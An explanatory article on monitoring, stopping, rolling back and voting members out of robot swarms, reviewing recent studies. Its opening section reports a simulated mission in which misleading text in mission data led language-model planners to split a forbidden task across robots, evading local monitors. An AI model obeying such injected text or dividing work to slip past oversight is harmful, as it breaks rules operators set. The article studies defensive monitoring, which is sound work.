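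The system numbers each robot's reports to find gaps. If reports 1, 2 and 4 arrive from a robot, report 3 must exist but has not arrived. The mission computer also has a clock that ticks once a second, so it can detect when a robot has sent nothing for too long. Squad coordinators pass details of any gaps upwards with their results.

### Results from a simulated mission

The researchers tested this on a simulated mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. Language models planned the robots' tasks, and misleading text in the mission data led the models to divide a forbidden task among the robots. The group broke three rules: it gathered a prohibited combination of information about one site, it exceeded its transmission budget, and one robot entered a restricted zone without prior authorisation. The researchers ran the mission under three conditions: with all messages arriving, with one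 report lost, and with one robot's radio jammed.

| Monitor | All messages arrive | One lost report | One jammed robot | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitors only | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Ordinary central monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Proposed system | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The proposed system and the ordinary central monitor each found six of the nine violations. Unlike the central monitor, the proposed system returned "unknown" in the other three cases, so an operator would know to pause or investigate.

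The pattern was the same for three other group rules. Across all four sets of tests, the central monitor gave nine false all-clears and the proposed system gave none. Neither raised a false alarm on a mission that followed the rules.

Kekatos and colleagues also simulated 400 missions with noisy measurements and tried to identify the ones over budget. The sum of the four robots' readings separated these from the rest almost perfectly, while a single robot's reading did no better than chance.

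### What the tests assume

Some of these results follow from the design. In 500 further missions with a randomly lost report, the central monitor gave a false all-clear every time and the proposed system never did. This was almost inevitable, because the central monitor could not register a gap, while the proposed system turns every detected gap into "unknown". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that such figures do not measure how accurate the system would be in real operations.

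A more useful test removed parts of the system. Without the check for missing numbers, the system gave one false all-clear after the lost report. It gave two false all-clears when a robot was silent and the clock had been removed. An ordinary central monitor would therefore need both the check and the clock.

Engineers also have to write the rules in advance, and the researchers assumed those rules were correct when testing. They used the violations their own system found when every message arrived as the ground truth. This let them measure the effect of missing messages, but not determine whether 900 bytes was the right budget or whether a fourth rule was needed.

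The robots must also report accurately. In one experiment, every robot under-reported its transmissions, so the total appeared to be 800 bytes. A separate radio receiver measured the actual total of 1,200 bytes. Without the receiver, the swarm would have appeared to be within its budget.

The monitor is also centralized. The robots may choose their own movements, but one trusted computer does the final check. If that computer fails or an attacker takes it over, nothing checks the group properties. Moving the check onto the robots is difficult because they have to work out the order of events, assemble a consistent picture of the group and sometimes agree on a verdict.

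### Two robots and a zone for one

Suppose only one robot at a time may be in a narrow zone. Robot A logs that it left at 10.4 s, and robot B logs that it entered at 10.5 s. According to the logs, the zone was empty for 0.1 s. But each clock may be wrong by up to 0.2 s, so A left between 10.2 and 10.6 s, and B entered between 10.3 and 10.7 s. They may have been in the zone together for up to 0.3 s, or the zone may have been empty for up to 0.5 s. If the two clock errors are independent and equally likely to take any value in the range, the chance of an overlap is about 28%.

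In 1991, Robert Cooper and Keith Marzullo introduced two terms for such cases. A property *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one order of events that fits the records. It *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such order. Here, the two robots possibly overlapped, but not definitely.

Engineers have to choose whether "possibly" or "definitely" should raise an alarm. If "possibly" is enough, the monitor misses no overlap, but it raises an alarm whenever B logs its entry less than 0.4 s after A logs its exit, even if the zone was empty in between. If the alarm requires "definitely", the monitor can miss an overlap of almost 0.8 s.

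The robots can avoid the problem if B enters only after it receives a message from A confirming that A has left. The message establishes that A left before B entered, however wrong the clocks are. But if the message never arrives, B never enters, so the rule ensures safety but not liveness.

A central computer does not remove the uncertainty. It could timestamp each message on arrival with its own clock instead of relying on the robots' clocks, but differences in message delay would cause the same kind of error.

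### The number of possible orders

Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) describe Cooper and Marzullo's method as a search through the states that the group could have passed through. The number of states grows as quickly as it does in model checking. If ten robots each log ten events and nothing restricts the order, the group has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible states.

Clocks with a known maximum error rule out most of the possible orders of events, because only events with similar timestamps can have happened in either order. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* finds that, under reasonable assumptions, using clocks takes less computation than using only the order that can be inferred from messages.

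Even so, the calculation can be slow for robots, whose positions and speeds change continuously. Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, developed a method that finds every moment at which a group may have violated a property. In tests on 6 s recordings of artificial signals with clock errors of up to 0.05 s, it could process up to 57 signals in less than 6 s when the property was that every signal was above zero at once. For two properties that also involved time limits, the maximums were 9 and 6 signals.

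The method needs the complete recording, so it can only run afterward. To save time, it overestimates the set of possible violations, which can cause false alarms but not missed violations. Each basic condition can involve only one robot. "A is in the zone and B is in the zone" fits this form, but a transmission budget does not, because checking it requires adding up values from several robots.

*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) compares exact and approximate methods on a simulated drone swarm. The exact method took between 2.65 and 322 s, and it exceeded the time limit with four drones and the largest clock errors. The fastest approximate method took less than 16 ms in every case, but it can return an inconclusive verdict when the exact method would return a definite one.

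### Snapshots of a moving group

Even a simple count can go wrong if the robots report at different moments. Suppose a robot needs a digital permit to enter the zone, and A sends the only permit to B. If a monitor asks A before A sends the permit and asks B after the permit arrives, both report having it and the monitor counts two. If the monitor asks A after the permit has left and B before it arrives, the monitor counts none. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008) warn in *Global Predicate Detection* that without a common time, a monitor can detect a condition that was never true at any instant.

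*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a method for recording the state of a whole system without synchronised clocks. One robot records its own state and sends a marker message to the others. When another robot receives its first marker, it records its state and sends markers of its own. Each robot also records any ordinary messages that arrive on a link after it has recorded its state but before the marker on that link. If the robots share a single permit and it is travelling between robots A and B, the snapshot includes it as a message, so the total is always one. The method requires every link to deliver messages in the order they were sent.

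The snapshot may not match the group's state at any instant, but it is consistent with every message the robots sent and received. This is enough to detect a *stable property*, which stays true once it becomes true. Chandy and Lamport give deadlock as an example. If a snapshot shows robots blocking one another in a doorway, they are still doing so when the snapshot is complete, unless someone has intervened.

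A brief overlap in the zone is not stable. It can begin and end between two snapshots, so repeated snapshots could miss it.

### Monitors that work as equals

*Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitoring method that needs no central computer. Each robot has a monitor that sends its observations to every other monitor that needs them. Because the robots' clocks differ, a monitor treats each timestamp as a range of possible times. It gives a verdict only for the period in which its record of events is certain to be complete.

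Suppose the clocks may be wrong by up to 0.2 s, and the latest reports from two other robots are timestamped 10.9 s and 11.3 s. The monitor has complete information up to 10.9 − 0.2 = 10.7 s. If a definite answer would require more precise clocks, the monitor's verdict is "inconclusive".

The method requires every message to arrive eventually and every robot to keep reporting. If one robot stops reporting, the period that the others can judge stops growing. Henry and colleagues had not yet implemented the method, and they note that sending every observation to every monitor requires a lot of communication. If 20 robots each send one report a second to all the others, the network carries 380 messages a second, compared with 20 if they report to one computer. *Decentralized Predicate Detection over Partially Synchronous Continuous-Time Signals* (2023) includes tests on drone signals, but its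 decentralised method handles only combinations of conditions that each concern one robot.

With monitors like these, one robot may have a verdict while another is still waiting. This matters when the robots must act together, for example by all pausing at once. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail. The lecture notes *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* add that this holds even if every message eventually arrives. The robots cannot tell a failed robot from a slow one, so they may keep waiting for a message from a robot that has failed.

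The theorem shows that such a group might never decide, not that this is likely. A group can agree if messages have a known maximum delay, and practical systems usually rely on time limits.

Robots can share proof of a violation without such a protocol. Any robot that has all four transmission reports can forward them, and the others can add up the bytes themselves. An all-clear is harder to share because it also depends on reports that may be missing.

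### Why "unknown" is unavoidable

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a central monitor must sometimes answer "unknown". A monitor is *sound* if it never gives a false all-clear or a false alarm, *decisive* if it never answers "unknown", and *available* if it answers by every deadline. No monitor can be all three if proof of a violation requires reports from at least two robots, messages have no maximum delay, and an attacker can block them.

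The transmission budget example shows why. In one case, each of the four robots sends 300 bytes, but the attacker blocks the fourth robot's report. In the other, the fourth robot sends nothing. Either way, the monitor has the same three reports, totaling 900 bytes. If it has to choose between "violation" and "no violation" by the deadline, it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

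The proof covers violations that a limited number of events can establish and that later events cannot undo, such as exceeding a budget or having too many robots in a zone. A rule such as "somebody must watch sector B" is different, because a late report can show that somebody was watching. To establish that nobody was, the monitor needs every robot to confirm that it has reported everything for that period.

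A monitor can avoid the dilemma if one robot holds all the evidence, if messages have a known maximum delay, or if there is no deadline. Most robot groups cannot wait indefinitely, so engineers choose a timeout after which the monitor treats silence as a fault.

### Accounting for every robot

The monitor can detect a missing numbered report only when a later one arrives, so it cannot detect the loss of a robot's last report from the numbers alone. Kekatos and colleagues therefore make each robot regularly send a short summary with the number of its latest report and the time. If the summary also fails to arrive, the monitor eventually marks the robot as silent.

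They tested several reporting policies on the rule against gathering a prohibited combination of information. In their model, a report takes 96 bytes and a summary takes 24.

| What each robot sends | Bytes per robot per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports and summaries | 364 | 0 of 69 checks | 26 of 69 | yes |
| Half the reports, all summaries | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | no |
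| Summaries only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | no |
| All reports, no summaries | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 | yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 | no |

Leaving out the summaries reduced the data by less than 7% and caused 25 false all-clears. Leaving out half the reports caused no false all-clears, but it made the monitor useless, because it always returned "unknown" and could no longer detect the violation.

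If a robot watching sector B falls silent, it may have left the group and gone home, leaving the sector unwatched, or it may still be there with its radio jammed by an attacker. When the monitor assumed that silent robots had left and no longer had duties, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it assumed that they were still present, it left 27 checks undecided that the robot's departure had already settled. Both errors disappeared when robots announced their departure in a numbered message that the system stored like any other report. A robot that breaks down suddenly cannot send such a message, so the monitor would still return "unknown".

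### Losing a coordinator

Squad coordinators can fail too. Kekatos and colleagues simulated the destruction of a coordinator that had received reports but not yet forwarded them. When the coordinator numbered the reports, its successor started a new sequence, which hid the loss, and the monitor gave false all-clears for 22 checking intervals, until the mission ended. When the robots numbered their own reports, the gap became visible after 7 intervals, once the affected robot reported again.

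Changing the monitor's verdict from "all clear now" to "all clear up to time T" removed the remaining false all-clears. T is the latest time for which every robot has accounted for its reports, and in these tests it was on average 4.3 intervals in the past. If a robot is jammed, T stops advancing, so the verdict remains correct for the period up to T but becomes less useful over time.

The system in the simulated mission assigned its numbers at the coordinators, so it could have given false all-clears after losing a coordinator. The later paper also explains that without the new time stamps, a monitor keeps reporting "all clear" from when a robot falls silent until the time limit expires. The earlier finding of no false all-clears therefore applies only to the faults in those tests.

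Recovering the missing reports also requires robots to keep each report until the mission monitor confirms receiving it. With this change, robots could resend missing reports, and all six test runs reached a verdict. When robots instead deleted a report as soon as their coordinator confirmed receiving it, the evidence was gone and the verdict stayed "unknown". The paper does not deal with the loss of the mission monitor itself, so the system still depends on one computer.

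### Hazards that nobody specified

All these monitors check properties that somebody has written down. In their study of the simulated mission, Kekatos and colleagues list objectives outside the written policy as a remaining risk. Written properties can also be wrong. When the researchers tested legitimate missions that resembled violations, they found that one of their rules needed an exception for authorised actions.

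The time period in a rule also affects which violations the monitor can detect. A budget of 900 bytes a minute allows four robots to send 1,200 bytes over two minutes. A longer period lets the monitor detect slower violations but requires it to store more reports.

Monitoring the effects of hazards instead of their causes can catch hazards that nobody foresaw. A rule such as "no more than 20 robotaxis may be stationary in traffic at once" would have triggered an alarm in both San Francisco and Wuhan, although the likely causes were different. Somebody still has to recognise that many stationary cars are dangerous before writing such a rule. Outlier detection by neighbours needs less foresight, but it cannot find a fault that most of the group shares.

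Henry and colleagues suggest that programs may eventually learn specifications from a system's behaviour, but that behaviour may be unsafe. In the cloakroom tests, robots often crowded the fire exit, so a program that learned from those runs could have treated crowding as normal.

Complete logs are useful even when no monitor raised an alarm. After engineers discover a new hazard, they can write a property for it and check old recordings for earlier occurrences. A method like Koll and Abbas's suits this task because it works on complete recordings.

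### The cost in messages and delay

Kekatos and colleagues' system calculates verdicts quickly. In their tests, the mission monitor checked 1,000 simulated robots in 1.2 ms. The time from a robot sending a message to the resulting verdict was typically 3.7 ms, or 42 ms when the network lost 10% of messages and had to resend them.

Detecting silence takes much longer. With a time limit of 2 s, ordinary delays caused about three false reports of silence per mission. A limit of 10 s eliminated these, but the monitor then took about 9 s to detect a jammed robot. The researchers preferred a limit of 5 s, which caused one false report every two missions and let the monitor detect jamming after about 4 s.

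Monitoring also adds traffic to the network it may be meant to protect. Four robots that each send 364 bytes of monitoring data per reporting period send 1,456 bytes in total. These reports alone would exceed a budget of 900 bytes for the same period if they counted towards it.

Many collisions happen too quickly for a monitor with a delay of several seconds to prevent them. The two robots in the corridor collided 0.3 s after they started to brake, so each robot must still rely on its own sensors and brakes to avoid a crash. In the robotaxi queue example, more than 400 cars stopped within ten minutes. A monitor that took 5 s to detect the first stopped car would still leave almost all of that time for a response.

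## Stopping or rolling back a fleet that has no leader

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operators or the robots have to respond by restoring earlier software, restoring earlier data or plans, reversing a physical effect, or stopping.

| Action | Example | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Restore software | Reinstall last month's driving rule | Wrong map entries made under the newer rule |
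| Restore shared data or plans | Return to this morning's map and task list | The places where robots and shelves now stand |
| Reverse a physical effect | Carry a misplaced shelf back | The fault that misplaced it |
| Stop | Every robot brakes | Software, data and whatever the robots are blocking |

In computing, *rollback* means returning to a recorded earlier state. A computer can restore a program or a map from an exact copy, but it cannot restore a warehouse floor that way. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) treats the outside world as something that cannot roll back. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Similarly, a robot that carries a misplaced shelf back is doing a new job, which takes time and floor space and can itself go wrong.

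Reinstalling old software does not correct the data that a bad update has already written. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978), in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*, distinguish a *fault*, such as a bad program, from an *error*, the incorrect information that the fault produces. Suppose an update makes robots mark a blocked aisle as open. Reinstalling the old software prevents further wrong entries, but the robots still rely on the existing ones and drive into the blocked aisle.

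### How a stop can cause a collision

Stopping a fleet does not return it to an earlier state, and it can create a new hazard. Stopped robotaxis obstructed emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and the pilot of the Orlando drone show let it continue because he judged pausing to be riskier. Randell and colleagues noted in 1978 that computers on aircraft and spacecraft can tolerate only a momentary interruption.

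Robots can also collide if they receive a stop command at different times. Suppose two robots drive one behind the other at 2 m/s, 1 m apart, and each needs 1 m to stop. If both brake together, they stop 1 m apart. If the front robot receives the command 1 s before the rear one, the rear robot continues at full speed and hits the front robot just as the command reaches it.

To avoid contact when one robot follows another, the gap between them must be larger than their speed multiplied by the difference in the stop command's arrival times. At 2 m/s with a 1 m gap, the command must reach the rear robot less than 0.5 s after it reaches the front one. A rear robot that measures the gap itself can brake before the command arrives, so a stop command should never replace collision avoidance.

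### The domino effect

Restoring data is harder for a group than for one robot, because robots act on one another's messages. If a robot returns to a state saved before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a state saved before it received that message. Otherwise the receiver relies on a message that the sender has no record of sending.

Brian Randell described the *domino effect* in 1975. As *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) summarises it, a single error can make several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover if they have not coordinated their recovery.

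Suppose robots A, B and C divide up a warehouse's aisles and tell one another which aisles they have claimed. All three save their state at the start and then whenever it is convenient: A at minutes 5 and 11, B at minute 7, and C at minutes 3 and 9. At minute 12, C detects that its data is corrupted and returns to its latest saved state.

| Robot | Returns to minute | Message this cancels |
|---|---|---|
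| C | 9 | to B at minute 10 |
| B | 7 | to A at minute 8 |
| A | 5 | to C at minute 6 |
| C | 3 | to B at minute 4 |
| B | 0 | to A at minute 2 |
| A | 0 | to C at minute 1 |
| C | 0 | none |

One corrupted record costs all three robots 12 minutes of work, although they had saved five states between them since the start.

The robots are also still where they were at minute 12. A's restored record may place it at the charging dock when it is actually in an aisle, carrying a shelf. Before A moves, it has to measure its actual position and load, then correct the record.

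### A consistent recovery point

A *consistent recovery point* is a set of saved states, one for each robot, in which every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. A message can be recorded as sent but not received, because it may still be on its way. Elnozahy and colleagues call the most recent such set the *recovery line*. If A, B and C had all saved at minute 9, those states would have been consistent, and each robot would have lost only 3 minutes.

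A coordinator can produce such a set by telling every robot to pause and save. A leaderless group can instead use the marker messages of Chandy and Lamport's snapshot method, or save at an agreed time if the robots' clocks are roughly synchronised. Robots can also attach information about their saved states to ordinary messages, which the receiver uses to decide whether it must save its own state before acting on the message. This method needs neither a coordinator nor extra messages.

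The assumptions behind these methods suit computers in a building better than a swarm. The survey deals with a fixed number of processes that fail by halting, and most of its methods assume that the network never splits. But robots drive out of radio range, and a faulty robot may send wrong data for an hour before anybody notices. The latest consistent set then also contains the wrong data, so the group has to go back to an older one.

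### Old and new software in one corridor

Changing the software of a whole fleet takes time, and meanwhile robots running different versions meet. Suppose the old software makes a robot move to its left when it meets another robot, and the new software makes it move to its right. Two robots running the same version pass each other safely. But if they run different versions, they move to the same side of the corridor, because they face opposite directions, and are still head-on. Testing each version only among robots that run it would not reveal this hazard.

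If a fraction p of the robots have the new software and robots meet at random, the chance that an encounter is between a robot with the new software and one with the old is 2p(1 − p).

| Robots updated | Two old robots | One old, one new | Two new robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 98% | 0.04% | 4% | 96% |

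A gradual rollback takes the fleet through the same mixtures of old and new software in reverse. Suppose engineers update a tenth of the fleet every hour, and there are 60 encounters between robots an hour across the fleet. Over the ten hours of the release, 200 of the 600 encounters are mixed. If the engineers roll back at the same rate from 50%, they cause another 100 mixed encounters, as many as if they had finished the release. At 80%, rolling back causes about 180 more and finishing causes about 20.

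If the only problem is that the robots are running a mixture of old and new versions, completing the release is safer than rolling it back once more than half the robots have the update. But if the new version itself is faulty, completing the release spreads the fault to every robot. Engineers can tell the two problems apart only if they record which version each robot in an incident was running.

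### Three ways to change versions

Engineers usually release software gradually so that they find faults while few robots have the new version. This works well for faults in a single robot, and it reveals problems between versions early because the first updated robots mostly meet robots that haven't been updated. But when 1% of the fleet is updated, only one encounter in 10,000 is between two updated robots, so a fault that occurs only in those encounters can go unnoticed until many robots have the new version. Updating one building at a time reduces problems between versions and reveals faults between updated robots sooner, because robots then mostly meet others with the same version.

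With a simultaneous switch, every robot installs the new software in advance and starts using it at an agreed time. Old and new versions run together only for as long as the robots' clocks differ, but any fault in the new version reaches the whole fleet at once. A robot that misses the switch remains a hazard until somebody finds it. If two robots in a hundred miss it, about 4% of encounters are between robots running different versions. In Orlando, two of the 500 drones missed a change of settings.

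The switch should also happen while the robots are standing still and apart, since a robot that switches while passing another could change sides. That requires stopping the fleet, which carries the risks described above.

The third way is to release an intermediate version that can pass on either side. At first it always passes on the left, so it is compatible with the old software. Once every robot has it, the operators change the setting to "right", and they can change it back without reinstalling anything. The new setting still has to reach every robot, so the operators could add a check that lets two robots pass on the right only if each has confirmed to the other that it will, and otherwise makes them pass on the left.

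The check fails if one confirmation arrives and the other gets lost, because one robot then goes right and the other goes left. Adding more confirmations doesn't solve this, since the last one can always get lost. It is safer for both robots to slow down until each can see which way the other is moving. A lost message then delays the robots by a few seconds instead of causing a crash.

### Rollback with an honest record

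In 2026, Xue Qin and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology published several proposals for updating robots. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a crash in the middle of an update. If the updating program crashes while the robot is running the new version on trial, before the log contains a final result, the log may record a failed update even though the new version keeps running.

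The rule requires the program to prepare a way to restore the old version and set a deadline for the trial before making the change. If anything goes wrong, the program tries to restore the old version and only then records the result. It writes "rolled back" if the restoration worked and "failed" if it did not, in which case a person must check what the robot is running.

Qin and colleagues provoked failures at 12 points in the update software for a robot arm, in 1,200 trials. The log matched the running version in all 600 trials with the rule and in 200 of the 600 without it. They acknowledge that most of this difference follows by definition, because the comparison system omitted the restoration. The more informative result is that their program handled every failure as intended, 95% of the time within 335 ms.

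A matching log does not mean the robot is safe. In 200 of the 600 successful trials, the researchers made the restoration fail. The new version kept running and the log recorded "failed", which counted as a match. All the trials also ran within a single process, and the method cannot handle a process that the operating system kills.

### The same rule for a fleet

The paper also describes a protocol for several hosts, the computers that manage the robots. Each host tries the new version and sends its vote to a coordinator. If all vote to proceed within a time limit, the coordinator tells them to keep the new version. If any host votes against it or doesn't answer in time, all must return to the previous version. Qin and colleagues give a safety argument for this protocol but have neither built nor measured it.

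Every host keeps its own log, so the coordinator is not the authority on what each host is running, but the hosts cannot finish an update without it. If the coordinator crashes after the hosts have voted to proceed, hosts that wait will keep running a version that nobody has approved. If one host rolls back on its own, the fleet may end up running mixed versions when the coordinator restarts and tells the others to proceed.

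Treating silence as a vote against the update is cautious, but in a large fleet it can block most good updates. If each of 100 hosts has a 1% chance of being out of contact, all of them answer only 37% of the time. The protocol also doesn't prevent encounters between hosts with different versions, because hosts may start their trials at different times, and a host that fails to restore the old version still has the new one after the others have gone back.

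### Staged checks and a benchmark

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) requires a new software version to pass four kinds of checks before it may control a robot. The checks test whether other software can still call it, whether existing safety rules still constrain it, whether its behaviour has changed for the worse, and whether the robot can still recover or roll back. The new version runs first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then in *shadow mode*, alongside the active version but without controlling the robot.

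This was tested on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. With every upgrade installed directly, the arm completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox had missed.

Shadow mode would be less useful for the passing rule. A robot in the corridor would still move left under its old software while the new software only computed a move to the right. The other robot would react only to the move left, so the test would not show what happens when the new software is in control.

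Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases in which behaviour drifted after activation. That may be acceptable for one robot arm with a person nearby. If ten robots each had a 79.8% chance of rolling back, independently of the others, all ten would return to the old version only about 10% of the time. On average, two would keep the new version, and about a third of encounters between two robots would be between one running the old version and one running the new.

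*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests of how well people can control single robots and fleets, including fleets whose members run different versions. It measures, among other things, how often an upgrade makes a rollback necessary and how quickly a person can intervene. A test can detect the corridor problem only if it puts two versions in the same corridor. If each version is tested separately, a fleet could score perfectly on upgrade safety and still have the problem.

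For recovery, the benchmark measures whether a robot contains a failure locally, whether help from other robots works, and whether the robot calls for a person when appropriate. Its design draws on the group's earlier work on *federated* fleets, where each robot is controlled by one persistent agent of its own and federation is meant to coordinate the robots. When the benchmark appeared, one of the earlier papers was still under review, and the group cautioned that the runtime design behind the benchmark had not completed peer review.

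### Who may order a stop

If any robot may stop the whole fleet, one faulty robot can halt all of them. If each of 100 robots raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, the fleet would stop every 10 hours on average. Requiring two robots to raise the alarm within the same minute would nearly eliminate stops from independent false alarms, but a danger that only one robot can detect would no longer stop the others.

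A compromise is to let any robot stop itself and its immediate neighbours, but require more evidence to stop the whole fleet. A human operator can provide that evidence or order the stop, as long as the command reaches the robots. Permanently excluding a robot is less urgent, so the group has time to vote on it.

### Voting a robot out

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests such votes in swarms that new robots can join at any time. The robots record their votes on a *blockchain*, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of. Each block of entries contains a code calculated from the block before it, so robots can detect any change to an old entry. A program stored in the record, called a *smart contract*, counts the votes without a central computer.

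The robots drove at random over black and white tiles and estimated together what share was white. The correct answer was 25%. Simple dishonest robots always reported 0%, while subtler ones reported 9 percentage points less than the group's average. The swarm excluded robots in four steps:

1. About every 8 minutes, each robot checks the recent reports. It suspects groups of three or more robots with nearly identical reports or, if there are none, robots whose reports are far from the average.
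2. If at least half the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, propose a removal, the contract opens a vote.
3. The robots have five blocks' time to submit lists of suspects.
4. The contract removes each robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it.

A new robot may vote only after contributing a set number of valid reports. The researchers compared thresholds of 1 and 10 in simulated swarms that started with 12 robots, running each setting ten times.

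| Dishonest robots at the start | Newcomers | With a threshold of 10 | With a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | half dishonest | fewer honest robots removed | more honest robots removed |
| 0 | all dishonest | up to 80% of the swarm dishonest, under 33% at the end | up to 100% dishonest, still high at the end |
| 0 | half dishonest | subtle dishonest robots almost eliminated | more of them remain |

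The swarm could recover when 80% of its members were dishonest because most of the dishonest robots could not vote yet, and the outcome depends on the share of voters that are dishonest. The recovery also came in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped letting dishonest robots join.

With a threshold of 1, dishonest newcomers soon helped vote out the honest founding members. Only the founders could add blocks to the blockchain, so losing too many of them could stall it and leave the swarm unable to remove anybody.

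The researchers also tested each of the four combinations of threshold and dishonest behaviour once with real robots, starting each run with eight robots. The swarm's size changed much as it did in the simulations. These runs are a useful check, but one per combination is too few to estimate how often the method fails.

Voting also removed honest robots, especially when the dishonest ones were subtle. Honest robots' reports become more alike as they approach the right answer, and the rule against collusion can wrongly flag this as cheating. Zakir and colleagues do not present the detection rule as their main contribution, and each robot could use a different one. The rule they tested also considers only recent reports, so a dishonest robot could behave well until it is allowed to vote. Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots over longer periods.

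### Too slow for an emergency

If a robot starts to misbehave just after a check, the others may not check again for 500 s. A block takes at least 15 s, so the vote adds at least 75 s, long enough for a robot moving at 1 m/s to cover 75 m. The proposals also need time to spread, so the total is close to ten minutes even when communication works well. Blocks often take longer when robots rarely meet, and in the experiments robots could exchange data only within 13 cm.

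Zakir and colleagues therefore propose that humans decide in advance when an emergency pause applies and which decisions need their approval. The robots vote on routine matters within those limits, and humans can still intervene later. The experiments covered only the removal of robots, so nobody has yet tested how quickly such a pause would reach a swarm.

### Robots out of contact

Robots that are out of contact can change the result of a vote. Suppose ten honest and five dishonest robots may vote. If all of them vote, the dishonest robots submit a third of the lists, which is too few to exclude anyone by themselves. If five honest robots are out of range, the dishonest ones submit five of the ten lists, which is enough to exclude an honest robot.

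A group that loses contact with the rest of the swarm may also be unable to finish a vote. In a swarm with 12 founders, a founder that adds a block must wait for at least seven more blocks before it can add another. Four founders cut off from the others can therefore add at most four blocks, but a vote takes five.

If two separated groups both add blocks, their records conflict. When the groups meet again, all the robots adopt the record with the higher score and discard the other. The score depends on the number of blocks and who added them. A removal in the discarded record may therefore be lost, although robots have already acted on it.

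The excluded robot may not know about the decision either. The others ignore its information, but it can keep moving, so they still have to avoid it and can no longer rely on it to share the work of avoiding collisions. In the trials with real robots, the researchers waited two minutes after each removal before bringing in replacements.

A robot that is out of contact cannot receive orders, so its response must be programmed in advance. One solution is a permission to drive that expires unless the robot keeps renewing it. For example, each robot might have to pull over 30 s after its last contact. After that time, plus a margin for clock errors and braking, the others can treat a missing robot as stopped, provided it is working properly.

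But the same rule would stop the entire fleet if the network failed, as may have happened in Wuhan. The time limit should therefore be long enough for a robot to reach a place where it blocks nobody. When a robot regains contact, it should compare its software version and plans with those of the other robots before it drives among them again.
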